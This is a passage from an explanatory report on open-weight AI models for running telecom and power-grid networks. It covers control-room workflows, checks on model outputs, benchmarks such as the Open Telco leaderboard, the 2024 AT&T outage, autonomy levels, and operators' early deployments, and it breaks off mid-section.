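# Open-weight foundation models for operating telecom and power networks

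## How telecom and power networks are run, and what an open-weight model is

Open-weight foundation models for infrastructure are AI models that companies and universities train for running one kind of network, and whose trained parameters they publish for anyone to download. The best-documented releases are for telecom networks and the high-voltage electricity grid. For telecom, developers have mostly built language models, which read alarms, logs and technical standards. For the grid, they have built both language models and numerical models, which predict voltages and power flows. Both kinds are meant to speed up or take over work that people in control rooms do today, so they are hard to judge without a rough idea of that work.

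### A telecom incident, from alarm to closed ticket

A telecom operator watches its network from a network operations centre (NOC). Base stations, routers and the links between them send the centre a constant stream of telemetry: alarms, logs and performance counters.

Suppose a router carries traffic for a dozen radio sites, and one of its cards (replaceable circuit boards that hold some of its ports) fails. The card's ports go down, and the equipment at the far end of each link loses its signal and raises its own alarm. If the radio sites have no other path into the network, they become unreachable, neighbouring sites report broken links to them, and services start to fail. The engineer sees a burst of alarms from many devices, called an alarm storm, and has to identify the one fault that caused it.

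*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) simulates such storms on maps of real backbone networks. The median fault raised three alarms, about one in ten raised more than forty, and the worst raised 103. In 20 of 70 simulated faults, the broken component raised no alarm. A site that loses power, for example, cannot report anything, so the engineer has to infer the cause from the missing reports and from its neighbours' alarms. Alarms also go missing, repeat, and carry timestamps from unsynchronised clocks, so the earliest alarm may not come from the component that failed first.

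The alarms arrive in the operator's fault management system. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Model to Reason Over Telecom Network Incidents* describes the fairly standard steps that follow. The engineer first validates the alarm by checking whether the problem is real and still present. Many alarms clear by themselves, and engineers spend time on those too. The fault dashboard lists the active alarms, performance counters show whether traffic has dropped, and a topology view shows which equipment depends on which. Device logs give the detail, and another tool estimates how many customers have lost service. For the failed card, the topology view is probably the most useful of these, because it shows that all the silent sites connect through one router.

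Engineers then look for the root cause and fix the problem. They can make many fixes remotely, such as restarting a device, rerouting traffic or correcting a configuration. A dead card has to be replaced on site, so the engineer reroutes what she can and escalates to a field team. This limits automation, since a model can carry out only the remote work. Whether a repair needs a site visit also depends on the quality of the diagnosis. *Leveraging Multi-Agent System (MAS) and Fine-Tuned Small Language Models (SLMs)* (2025) describes a case in which an AI system traced an alarm to drift in a network clock, and the alarm cleared without a site visit.

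Finally, the engineer confirms that service has recovered and closes the trouble ticket with a close code, a short label for how the incident ended. NVIDIA uses these codes as the correct answers when it tests a model on this job.

### A day in a grid control room

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. PJM runs the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Its operators keep the system at 60 cycles a second by directing power producers to raise or lower their output (PJM, *What Happens in the Control Room*, 2026).

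At Britain's national electricity control centre, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*, a forecasting team begins estimating demand weeks in advance and refines the estimate until a day ahead. A second team plans the period from 24 hours to four hours ahead, including which circuits will be out of service and which generators are available. A third team covers the last four hours and dispatches the generators, which means instructing them minute by minute.

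Operators also need to know what the grid is doing now. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects measurements from the field every few seconds and lets operators switch remote equipment. An energy management system adds analysis software. Its state estimator turns incomplete and noisy measurements into a consistent estimate of voltages and power flows. The power-flow calculation uses that estimate to work out how electricity will move through the grid for a given pattern of generation and demand.

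The operators then check what would happen if something broke. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example on a synthetic grid. Three lines run side by side, one is out of service, and each of the other two carries about 70% of its limit. If one of those trips, the other would have to carry both loads, about 140% of its limit. Protective equipment would disconnect it, its load would move to other lines, and a blackout could follow. An operator can estimate the 40% overload in her head. The full calculation gave 34.8%, presumably because other routes picked up some of the flow.

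North American rules require this kind of assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run it every five. For a territory the size of the western US grid, one run can cover more than 9,000 outages. When a run reveals a problem, operators start with remedies that cost nothing, such as switching a capacitor to raise the local voltage. Next they change generator output, which costs money, and they cut off customers only as a last resort.

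Setting the generators is an optimisation problem. PJM calls on the cheapest plants first, but the cheapest combination may overload a line. AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) finds the lowest-cost settings that satisfy the full grid equations and every equipment limit. This can take hours on a utility-scale grid, according to Microsoft Research's *GridSFM* (2026). Much routine work therefore relies on the DC approximation, a linear shortcut that runs in seconds but cannot detect voltage problems because it treats voltage magnitudes as equal across the grid. It also ignores losses and reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work but helps hold voltages up.

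People still do most of the controlling. Anderson and colleagues describe operators who coordinate by voice with field crews and other control centres, and who distrust new tools that lack a long record of consistency. As of 2024, Anderson and colleagues knew of few or no machine-learning tools for outage analysis in utility control rooms. They attributed this to the grid's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

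### What makes a power-flow solution physically valid

Engineers describe a grid as a graph. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, set out the usual version: the nodes, or buses, are points where generators, consumers and lines meet, and the edges are lines and transformers. A power-flow solution gives every bus a voltage, which has a size and an angle. (The angle records how far the bus's alternating wave runs ahead of or behind the others.)

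For the solution to be physically possible, power must balance at every bus. What generators and incoming lines deliver there must equal what consumers and outgoing lines take away, for both ordinary and reactive power. The flow on each line, including losses, must also match what the voltages at its two ends would produce given the line's electrical properties. Changing the voltage at one bus changes the flow on every line attached to it, which upsets the balance at neighboring buses. Conventional solvers therefore guess the voltages, calculate the imbalance at each bus, adjust the voltages, and repeat until almost no imbalance remains.

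Numbers that fail these conditions describe a physically impossible grid state. For example, 300 megawatts cannot arrive at a bus and only 290 leave if nothing there consumes the difference, even though both figures may be within a few percent of the true values. A state can also obey the physics but be unacceptable because a line would overheat or a voltage would leave its permitted range. Engineers call a state feasible when it satisfies both the physics and the limits. Sometimes no generator setting is feasible for a given demand, and operators have to intervene, for instance by shedding load.

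### Foundation models and open weights

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can then adapt to many tasks. Domain adaptation means training a general model further on material from one field. Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that AT&T made its telecom model, OTel 2.0, this way, by training the general-purpose model Gemma 4 31B-IT further on telecom text.

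A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download its weights from the internet. Such a model appeals to network operators because they can run it on their own machines, keeping logs with customer and topology details in-house, and train it further on those logs. But OECD's *AI openness* notes that a developer who releases weights effectively gives up control over how others use them.

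The OECD treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can publish or withhold each component of a model separately, so a model with open weights may not be fully open.

| Component | What access to it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model, testing it, training it further |
| Training data | Looking for errors and gaps, and for test questions the model saw in training |
| Training and data-processing code | Repeating the training, or changing it |
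| Licence | Using, modifying and passing on the above, within its terms |

An open-source model must meet more requirements than an open-weight one. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to supply the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that it can legally share, on terms that guarantee freedom to use and modify them. The developer may withhold data for legal or privacy reasons if it describes that data in detail. This exception matters for telecom and power networks because their most useful records are confidential. When the Initiative tested the definition, the language models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed even though anyone can download their weights.

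Telecom publicity tends to blur the difference between "open-source" and "open-weight". Powell calls OTel 2.0 "open-source" and invites readers to download and fine-tune it, but open weights with a permissive licence are enough for that.

### Two kinds of model and how to check them

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can act on a network only through tools. The model writes a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. A model that works through a task in steps this way is called an agent. NVIDIA gives its NOC model 17 tools, including tools to query an alarm, run a remote action, open a trouble ticket and verify recovery. In a demonstration in *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026), the model extracted names, severities, sources and times from a set of alarms, called a root-cause analysis tool, and identified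 a broken fibre as the cause. It is hard to tell from such a case how much the model contributed to the diagnosis and how much the tool did. Language models can work on the power grid in the same way. *GridMind* (2025) connects one to conventional software that solves AC-OPF and tests the effects of losing lines and transformers, so the language model does not have to solve the equations itself.

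Microsoft's GridSFM is a numerical grid model, which involves no text. It takes in a grid's layout, generators, loads and line limits, and returns voltages, flows, generator settings and whether the case is feasible. Microsoft Research's *GridFM*, the page for the wider project, compares the approach to the one behind modern language and weather models. "Foundation" has a narrower meaning here, since one trained network covers many different grids but performs one family of calculations.

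A wrong diagnosis in fluent English reads just like a right one, and no equation exists to test it against. Someone has to compare it with outside evidence, such as the clause of the standard it relies on, the log lines, or what the technician found. Even evidence that looks solid can be weak. When NVIDIA scores its model by close code, it counts "Resolved" and "Issue Corrected" as the same answer, and matching such a general label doesn't establish that the model found the fault. An alarm that clears after the model's fix is better evidence, though some alarms would have cleared anyway.

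A predicted grid state, by contrast, can be checked against the power-flow equations without knowing the right answer. The imbalance at each bus shows how far the prediction is from being physically possible. Operating limits must be checked separately, even when the average error is low, because a voltage estimate that is half a percent off is harmless in the middle of the permitted range but can hide a violation at the edge. Sadric and colleagues similarly say that a forecast has to be accurate, while a proposed operating point has to be both accurate and feasible.

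Passing both checks shows only that the answer suits the grid described in the input data. If the data lists an open switch as closed, the model can return a valid solution for the wrong grid. Conventional software has the same weakness, which is why Anderson and colleagues insist on correct switch positions. In the model card for its *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)*, Microsoft Research tells users to use the model only for research and evaluation and to validate its outputs with trusted simulation tools or expert knowledge.

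### From the first benchmarks to OTel 2.0

The telecom effort began with a set of benchmarks for language models, which the GSMA, the mobile industry's global association, launched on 25 February 2025 with backing from Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Khalifa University and several operators. GSMA (2025) argued that general models misread technical standards and sometimes proposed fixes that could make a fault worse. Only two of the four initial datasets were about telecom, one on general telecom knowledge and one on documents from 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks. The other two tested mathematics and formal logic.

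A year later the GSMA moved from measuring models to helping produce them, launching Open Telco AI in Barcelona on 2 March 2026 with AT&T and the chipmaker AMD as founding supporters. One reason, according to GSMA (2026), was that only 16% of telecom deployments of generative AI concerned network operations. The initiative is a shared portal for models, data, computing power, benchmarks and community projects. AT&T contributed a family of models that it trained on public telecom documents and data, according to *Creating and Sharing Dedicated AI Models for the Telco Industry* (Markus, 2026). Khalifa University supplied a model for radio signals, and AdaptKey AI supplied one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron. AMD and the cloud firm TensorWave provide the computing power. Data came from Huawei's French arm, smaller firms such as NetoAI and Pleias, and universities including Leeds, Purdue, Yale and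 Texas at Dallas.

The GSMA lists two tiers of partner. The first tier has contributed data, models or use cases, and includes the operators Orange, KDDI, KPN, SK Telecom, SoftBank, Swisscom and Turkcell. The second tier, listed as participants, includes Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Vodafone, China's three big operators, Google Cloud and IBM. By the time *OTel* (2026), the paper on AT&T's first models, came out, the collection had grown to 30 models, including some that only search and rank documents. Users had downloaded them more than 16 million times by early May.

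Microsoft Research announced GridSFM on 13 May 2026, with an open version for research grids of up to 4,000 buses. OTel 2.0 followed on 24 July, according to Open Source For You's *GSMA, AT&T Open-Source OTel 2.0* (2026). It went to the top of the Open Telco AI leaderboard.

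## Choosing which operational tasks to give a model

An operator could use an open-weight telecom model to answer questions about 3GPP standards or to change the settings of live base stations. The same model may be good enough for the first job but far from good enough for the second, mainly because mistakes do much more harm in a live network. It therefore helps to sort tasks by what happens when the model makes a mistake that nobody notices straight away.

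### Telecom tasks in order of consequence

| Task | Input | Output | Available check | Cost of an error | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up standards | A question, 3GPP documents | An answer and the clause behind it | Read the clause | Wasted time, or a false belief that feeds a later decision | Yes |
| Summarising tickets | Ticket history, engineers' notes | A short account for the next shift | Compare with the ticket | An engineer repeats or misses a step | Yes, the ticket is still there |
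| Filtering alarms | Live alarms, topology | A shorter or grouped alarm list | Review a sample of the hidden alarms | A real fault goes unnoticed | The alarm comes back, the lost time does not |
| Diagnosing causes | Alarms, logs, counters, topology | A suspected fault with evidence | Test the suspect equipment; ask the technician | A longer outage, a wasted site visit | Mostly |
| Proposing a fix | A diagnosis, written procedures | Steps for an engineer | Engineer's review | An engineer carries out a harmful step | Yes, until someone acts |
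| Writing a configuration | The desired change, current settings | Commands or parameter values | Syntax check, lab test, second engineer | A hidden error waits for someone to load it | Yes, until someone loads it |
| Applying it | An approved configuration | A changed live network | Performance counters after the change | Lost service, perhaps far from the changed device | The setting usually, the effects not always |
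| Running a closed loop | Live telemetry and a goal | Repeated changes with no approval for each | Automatic limits, tests and rollback | The same error at many sites before anyone reacts | Harder, because changes pile up |

Engineers can catch most of the mistakes in the table before they load a configuration. Alarm filtering is the exception, because they can't review alarms they never see. The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do to an alarm. A reader's comment under NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* lists operations that a standard alarm interface supports, including acknowledging an alarm, clearing it and grouping it with others. If a model groups forty alarms under one suspected fault, an engineer can still find all forty, but clearing them removes them from the screen. A broken component may raise no alarm of its own, so a seemingly irrelevant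 alarm from a neighbouring component may be the only sign of the fault.

The checks are also weaker for tasks further down the table. An engineer can check an answer about a standard in a minute by reading the clause, but she may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until after the repair. A lab test of a configuration is reliable only to the extent that the lab resembles the real network.

### Three grid tasks

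The lowest-risk use of a language model in a grid control room is helping the staff. The model answers questions about operating procedures, alarms and study results, or summarizes them, and the operator can check its output against the originals. A mistake does little harm if the operator catches it before acting, but in an emergency there may not be time to check.

Outage screening suits a numerical model. The model takes the current state of the grid and a list of possible failures, and estimates which of them would push a line or a voltage past its limit. Engineers can run the full power-flow calculation on every case the model flags, so a false alarm only uses a little extra computing time. A missed case is much worse, because nobody studies it further and operators wrongly believe the grid would survive that failure. A later run can correct the mistake if the component has not failed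 by then. Utilities already run the full assessment routinely, so they could run a model alongside it and count the dangerous cases the model misses.

Choosing generator set-points has the highest stakes of the three tasks. The model takes in demand, generation costs, and the grid's layout and limits, and returns an output level for each plant. Software can test these set-points against the power-flow equations, the equipment limits and the N-1 rule before they are sent out, which is a better check than any in the telecom table. A bad set-point that gets through can overload equipment. Because generators take time to change output, the correction may take effect only after protective equipment has begun to disconnect lines. A safe but needlessly expensive set-point wastes money that can't be recovered.

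### AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024

Undoing a change may not immediately undo its effects. On 22 February 2024, AT&T took close to two hours to remove a faulty change from its mobile network and roughly ten more to restore service fully.

According to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, an employee added a new network element to expand capacity at 2:42 a.m. Central time, during a routine maintenance window. The element was misconfigured, and equipment downstream passed the error on. To stop the error from spreading, the network entered a "protect mode" that cut the voice and 5G data systems off from the radio towers. By 2:45 a.m., every AT&T Mobility user in the country had lost voice and 5G data.

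The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices. It blocked over 92 million voice calls and stopped more than 25,000 calls from reaching 911 centres. It also disconnected FirstNet, the network AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance services. FirstNet's infrastructure came back at 5:00 a.m.

Removing the bad element caused every phone to try to register with the network again at once, which overloaded the registration systems. Engineers spent hours shutting off access to congested systems and rebooting equipment. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some calls kept failing after that.

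Human error directly caused the outage, but an operator that wants a model to write or apply configurations should look at which checks failed. One employee wrote the faulty configuration and another loaded it, without the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. Lab testing had not found the problem. Any tests after installation were inadequate, and a downstream device lacked a control that would have contained the error. In a follow-up notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), the FCC judged that AT&T could probably have prevented or limited the outage by following industry practices that were almost a decade old or older. These practices include a documented plan for backing out of a change, a trial in a lab that simulates the target network, and a test after the change.

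A model that writes configurations faster would send more of them through the same review, which helps only if the review takes place. Automatic rollback, which several of the products below offer, would have shortened this outage but probably not prevented it, because three minutes were enough to disconnect everyone and the rush to re-register would have followed anyway.

### TM Forum's autonomy levels

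Telecom operators use a 0-to-5 scale, like the one for self-driving cars, to describe how much they have handed over to software. The scale comes from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) lists the five things the scale scores: awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision about what to do, its execution, and the intent (the goal).

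At Level 0, people run the network by hand with some help from monitoring tools. At Levels 1 and 2, software assists them and carries out steps they have defined in advance. At Level 3, according to a TM Forum report hosted by Nokia, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight. A Level 4 system handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution by itself in selected scenarios, while people still help set the goal. A Level 5 system does all of this in every scenario and sets its own goals.

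TM Forum awards Level 4 for one job in one part of the network, so an operator's Level 4 announcement applies only to "selected scenarios". Australia's NBN Co earned the level in June 2026 for maintaining service on its fixed wireless network when a weather condition called atmospheric ducting bends the radio signals. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback and no human intervention in the standard flow. By that month TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. Some people in the industry reject this approach, including an executive named Di Piazza, who argues in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* that automating a single function is not Level 4.

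Estimates of operators' overall level of network autonomy vary widely. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* covers a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, which is incompatible with an Accenture study, cited in the same article, that found 79% at Level 0 or 1. Le Maistre (2026), in *DSP Leaders World Forum*, reports that a May 2026 panel that included TM Forum's chief technology officer put most operators between 1.5 and 1.8.

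TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective, and companies have little reason to rate themselves low. A typical operator is therefore probably at Level 2 or below. Few are near Level 4 across all their operations. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, written with TM Forum, reports that 6% of operators run highly autonomous networks.

### What the 16% figure counts

The 16% figure that the GSMA cited at the launch of Open Telco AI is the share of the sector's generative AI projects that involve running the network. It comes from *Telco AI*, a market report that GSMA Intelligence published in January 2026. It does not measure the share of operators that use generative AI for this purpose or the share of projects that succeed.

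These deployment counts also include projects that are not yet in use. Projects still in trial or planning made up about 40% of GSMA Intelligence's tally of telecom AI for the second quarter of 2025, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA report*. Customer care accounted for nearly half of all AI deployments in 2025, generative or not, and network operations for just under 20%, according to TelecomLead's *Telecom Operators Accelerate AI Monetisation with New Revenue Models, Says GSMA Intelligence*.

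The GSMA blames the low share on models that misread network data and standards. That may be part of the reason, but the pattern would be the same even if the models were equally good at both jobs, because network errors do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, which annoys one customer who can ask for a person. Operators are interested in using AI for network work. In a GSMA Intelligence survey covered in RCR Wireless' *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence’s new report on AI-era assurance* (2026), 54% of operators named autonomous fault resolution as a priority for AI agents.

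### What named operators have models do

The clearest result from a live network comes from a system that only gives advice. NTT DOCOMO, Japan's largest mobile operator, switched on a set of AI agents across its network on 4 February 2026. They analyse traffic and alarms from more than a million devices, identify suspected faults and recommend actions to maintenance engineers. *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026) reports that response time for complex failures fell by more than half. The company published that figure three weeks after launch, so it must be based on few live failures or on earlier trials.

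DOCOMO's division of labour is worth copying. Preconfigured automation handles failures that have an established procedure, and AI agents handle the rest. The agents can save engineers the most work on these remaining failures, but engineers also have the least to check the agents' work against. The system runs on Amazon's managed AI service, so it is better evidence about the task than about open-weight models.

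Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, goes further and lets software make some changes. Its platform tunes radio settings such as antenna tilt and transmit power, and Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Cassava Autonomous Network* describes three agents:

- The monitoring agent collects performance data, forecasts how each cell will perform and recommends changes.
- The configuration agent applies low-risk changes by itself and sends high-impact ones to an engineer for approval.
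- The validation agent watches performance after a change, and rolls the change back if the results miss the operator's criteria.

Cassava reports results from an early deployment at Econet Zimbabwe. The time for a round of optimisation fell from four days to about one, approval of minor changes from two days to about ten minutes, and approval of major changes from 30 days to about five. Alarms fell by 5 to 10%. Applying a new tilt or power setting already took only minutes, so nearly all the time saved came from faster data gathering and approval. The figures don't show whether customers got better service or how often the validation agent had to reverse a change. They also come from Cassava itself, which sells the system. NVIDIA, which supplied the design that Cassava built on and promotes the platform, has been an investor in the company since October 2025, according to TechCabal's *Nvidia-backed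 Cassava wants to fix Africa’s network downtime with AI* (2026).

Telenor Maritime, which provides mobile coverage at sea, has a much smaller system in service. Software from the French firm BubbleRAN adjusts the power at which phones transmit, on two cells aboard a ship. It first tries a few settings in a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real network, and applies a change once it has approval. In their press release, carried by Total Telecom, the partners claim significant gains in performance and reliability but don't give figures or say who approves the changes. Telenor also describes a field trial in which staff use plain language to install and configure private 5G networks on ships.

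NTT DATA, an IT services company, is working on the problem that prolonged AT&T's outage, the surge of phones reconnecting when service returns. Its agent uses demand across the network to decide when and how to admit users on each cell. It has to avoid bringing the congestion back without keeping people offline whom the network could serve. In early 2026 NVIDIA reported that NTT DATA was deploying the agent with a large Japanese operator, but gave no results and did not say whether a person approves its decisions. In a second NTT DATA project, which NVIDIA (2026) described in June, agents look for slow declines in performance, investigate them and propose a remedy but do not carry it out.

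In a March 2025 NVIDIA post, *Telecom Leaders Call Up Agentic AI to Improve Network Operations*, Ilan wrote that SoftBank's Large Telecom Model "can automatically reconfigure the network" during events such as stadium matches. That month, SoftBank (2025) itself described a test in which the model predicted settings for base stations left out of its training data. In-house experts judged the predictions over 90% accurate, but SoftBank did not define accuracy, and any errors could matter a lot on a live base station.

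In October SoftBank (2025) announced that it had begun using the model internally. Before a fireworks festival in Tokyo, the model forecast the quality of service in each frequency band, and the forecasts were over 90% accurate against measurements from the day. That is a good first use, since SoftBank could check the forecasts once the event took place. The work on choosing base station settings was still at the testing stage.

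By March 2026, SoftBank (2026) had started to verify a group of agents that handle faults when engineers install or modify a base station, from analysis to carrying out the fix. A later SoftBank article describes agents that try settings in a test environment, with only those confirmed as safe going to the live network. The article acknowledges that AI's current role may be "limited to monitoring and analysis". In June, SoftBank's fault management earned a Level 3 certification for both its radio and core networks, as ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク、通信障害時にAIが自律対応する仕組みで国内初の「レベル3」認定* (2026) reported. The certification came fifteen months after NVIDIA wrote of automatic reconfiguration, and it is for a level at which people still oversee the decisions.

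Operators that let software change a live network mostly start with radio settings. A bad antenna tilt setting, for example, affects the area around one mast, and the operator can reverse it. According to Fierce Network, T-Mobile's chief technology officer said its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, though he did not say what kind of software chose them.

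### A rule for choosing the first task

The first task an operator gives a model should come up often, since that provides more cases to test on and more time to save. A person should be able to check the model's output against independent evidence in less time than it would take to do the task, and any missed error should do limited damage that the operator can fully reverse. NVIDIA and the IT firm Tech Mahindra advise operators to begin with incidents that are both frequent and high in impact. High impact is a good reason to want help with the diagnosis, but not to let a new model carry out the repair.

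Diagnosing incidents like the failed router card, which takes a group of radio sites offline, is a good first task for a model. Such faults are common, and an engineer can check the suspected router against the topology view in about a minute. The technician's findings later provide a firmer answer. The model itself changes nothing in the network, and a wrong diagnosis wastes a few minutes or, at worst, wastes a site visit and prolongs the outage.

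Adding a new element to the core of a mobile network, as AT&T did, meets none of the criteria for giving a task to a model. Operators do it less often, and each case differs from the last. A lab test may not show how an error would spread. AT&T's change was fully tested only on the live network, where the error took three minutes to reach every customer and more than 12 hours to clear up. A model could still help with a narrower part of the job, comparing the draft configuration with the company's design rules before a second engineer reviews it. A false warning would take a few minutes of the reviewer's time, and a missed error would leave her no worse off than without the model, as long as she still does the review.

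## Deciding between a specialised open model and a general one

An operator that has chosen a first task for a model, such as diagnosing faults like the failed router card, has four main options:

- It can pay for access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general models, such as GPT or Claude) and describe the task in the prompt.
- It can give that model more to work with, either a diagnostic procedure to follow or documents that a search has found. The second method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
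- It can download an open-weight model that someone has trained on telecom material, such as AT&T's OTel 2.0, and run it on its own machines.
- It can use several models, with software that sends each request to the cheapest one that is good enough.

Most of the published evidence compares specialised models with general models given only a plain prompt. These comparisons leave out general models given a good procedure, which are probably the strongest competitors to specialised ones and which an operator can try in an afternoon.

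### Open weights and telecom training are separate choices

The GSMA argues for specialised open models partly because they give operators more control. An operator that runs a model itself keeps its logs in-house, and nobody can cut off its access. In Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers*, the GSMA's Louis Powell pointed to recent efforts to restrict access to some proprietary models, and added that operators can build their own guardrails into an open one. The weights also stay the same until the operator changes them, so test results still apply to the model months later, whereas a company that sells access may have retired the tested version by then.

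Small models are also cheaper to run. In June 2026 Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi released TelecomGPT-R1, a telecom model with 27 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. According to its model card, *TelecomGPT-R1*, it fits on a single 80 GB GPU (a chip used to run AI models).

These are good reasons to want open weights, but they apply equally to a general open model such as Gemma 4 31B, which AT&T turned into OTel 2.0. Telecom training is worthwhile only if it makes a model of a given size better at the operator's tasks.

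That training can require little computing. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller version with 9 billion parameters, trained on one machine with eight GPUs. Data and people are harder to get. AT&T ran 700 billion tokens (word fragments) through another model to prepare the data for OTel 2.0, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*. Powell told Fierce Network that very few AI researchers work at telecom companies outside the US and China. An operator that downloads a finished model avoids most of this work at first. But 3GPP keeps revising its standards, so someone eventually has to retrain the model or supply the new documents through retrieval.

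Narrow training can also weaken a model's other skills. In Wang and colleagues' results, the final stage of training raised the fault diagnosis score from 42% to 75%, while the score on reading tables from the standards fell from 89% to 86%. The drop is small enough to be chance. A bigger worry is that all seven of their tests concern telecom, so they would not detect a loss of skill at writing code or following unusual instructions, both of which an agent needs to do.

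### Who leads the GSMA's leaderboard

General models led the GSMA's leaderboard through 2025. In October, GSMA (2025) ranked GPT-5 first with an average score of 65.6, followed by Grok 4 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The telecom model TSLAM-18B scored 49.9. However, AT&T's specially trained version of a Gemma model, with only 4 billion parameters, beat GPT-5's score of 80 on one test, TeleLogs, which measures how well models identify the cause of slow 5G connections.

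By mid-2026, specialised models had overtaken general ones. Wang and colleagues report an average of 82.1% for their 9-billion-parameter model, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% for GPT-5. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 89.6% in June (Middle East AI News, *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*, 2026). OTel 2.0 overtook it in July with 91.7%, and Powell wrote that specialised models held the top three places.

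| Date | Leader | Average | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4 (general) | 57.0 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (general), 51.4 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (general) | 65.6 | TSLAM-18B (telecom), 49.9 |
| June 2026 | TelecomGPT-R1 27B (telecom) | 89.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (general), 75.6 |
| July 2026 | OTel 2.0 (telecom) | 91.7 | Top three all telecom models |

The GSMA changed the set of tests between editions, so the averages show who led at each date and not how much models improved.

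The comparison with general models is out of date. In June, TelecomGPT-R1's developers compared it with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were already available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and the GSMA does not appear to have published scores for any of them. The leaderboard is good evidence that specialised models beat the general models of early 2026 on these tests, but it is unknown whether they beat today's.

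Results from a neighbouring field suggest that general models can improve a lot in a few months. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has models diagnose 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any root cause, and loses points for blaming components not at fault. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model in Wang and colleagues' comparison, got 30%. In later standings on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 52.5%. Telecom faults are different, but at least some of this progress probably carries over.

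GSMA staff are less impressed. In September, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* (Pearce, 2026) reported the GSMA's Naresh Chouhan's view that frontier models had improved but still did not perform well in telecom. Powell went further in Fierce Network, saying they were not getting much better at reading 3GPP standards. The GSMA's own results fit that claim poorly. On its test of identifying which 3GPP working group is responsible for an excerpt, GPT-4 scored 39 in the GSMA's first edition and GPT-5 scored 68 eight months later.

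Those numbers are shaky too. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, from January 2026, gives the newer GPT-5.2 only 54 on the same test. On telecom mathematics, GPT-5.2 scores 39, whereas GPT-5 scored 70 in October. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the questions or the method probably changed. The January run also used only 100 questions for most tests, which leaves a standard error of four to five points. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user called htkong asked why two Open Telco leaderboards give GPT-5 quite different scores, and got no reply.

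Other features of the leaderboard make small gaps hard to interpret:

- The average covers only the tests for which a model has a score, according to GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores*, so a model that skipped a hard test can rank higher than it should.
- TelecomGPT-R1's developers graded TeleLogs answers stage by stage, as they explain in a later paper, *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), whereas the GSMA's October method accepted only an exact match.
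- They also pasted the relevant tables into the prompt for the test on reading tables. If the general models had to answer without them, that explains part of the 14-point lead. A gap of 50 points on that one test, for example, would account for about half of it.

The organisations behind the leading models also helped to build the leaderboard. Khalifa University contributed evaluation tasks, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*. AT&T co-led the group responsible for TeleLogs, and the GSMA supplied some of OTel 2.0's training data. This isn't cheating, and the people who know telecom best were always likely to do both jobs. But the overlap makes it more likely that the models were trained on the kinds of question in the tests. For instance, about a tenth of Wang and colleagues' training examples are about why a 5G download fell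 below 600 megabits per second, the same question as in TeleLogs. An operator's own incidents will be less similar to the training data.

### How much a diagnostic procedure helps

Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, studied the effect of making a model work through a fixed set of checks before it names a cause. They used TeleLogs, where each case has eight possible causes.

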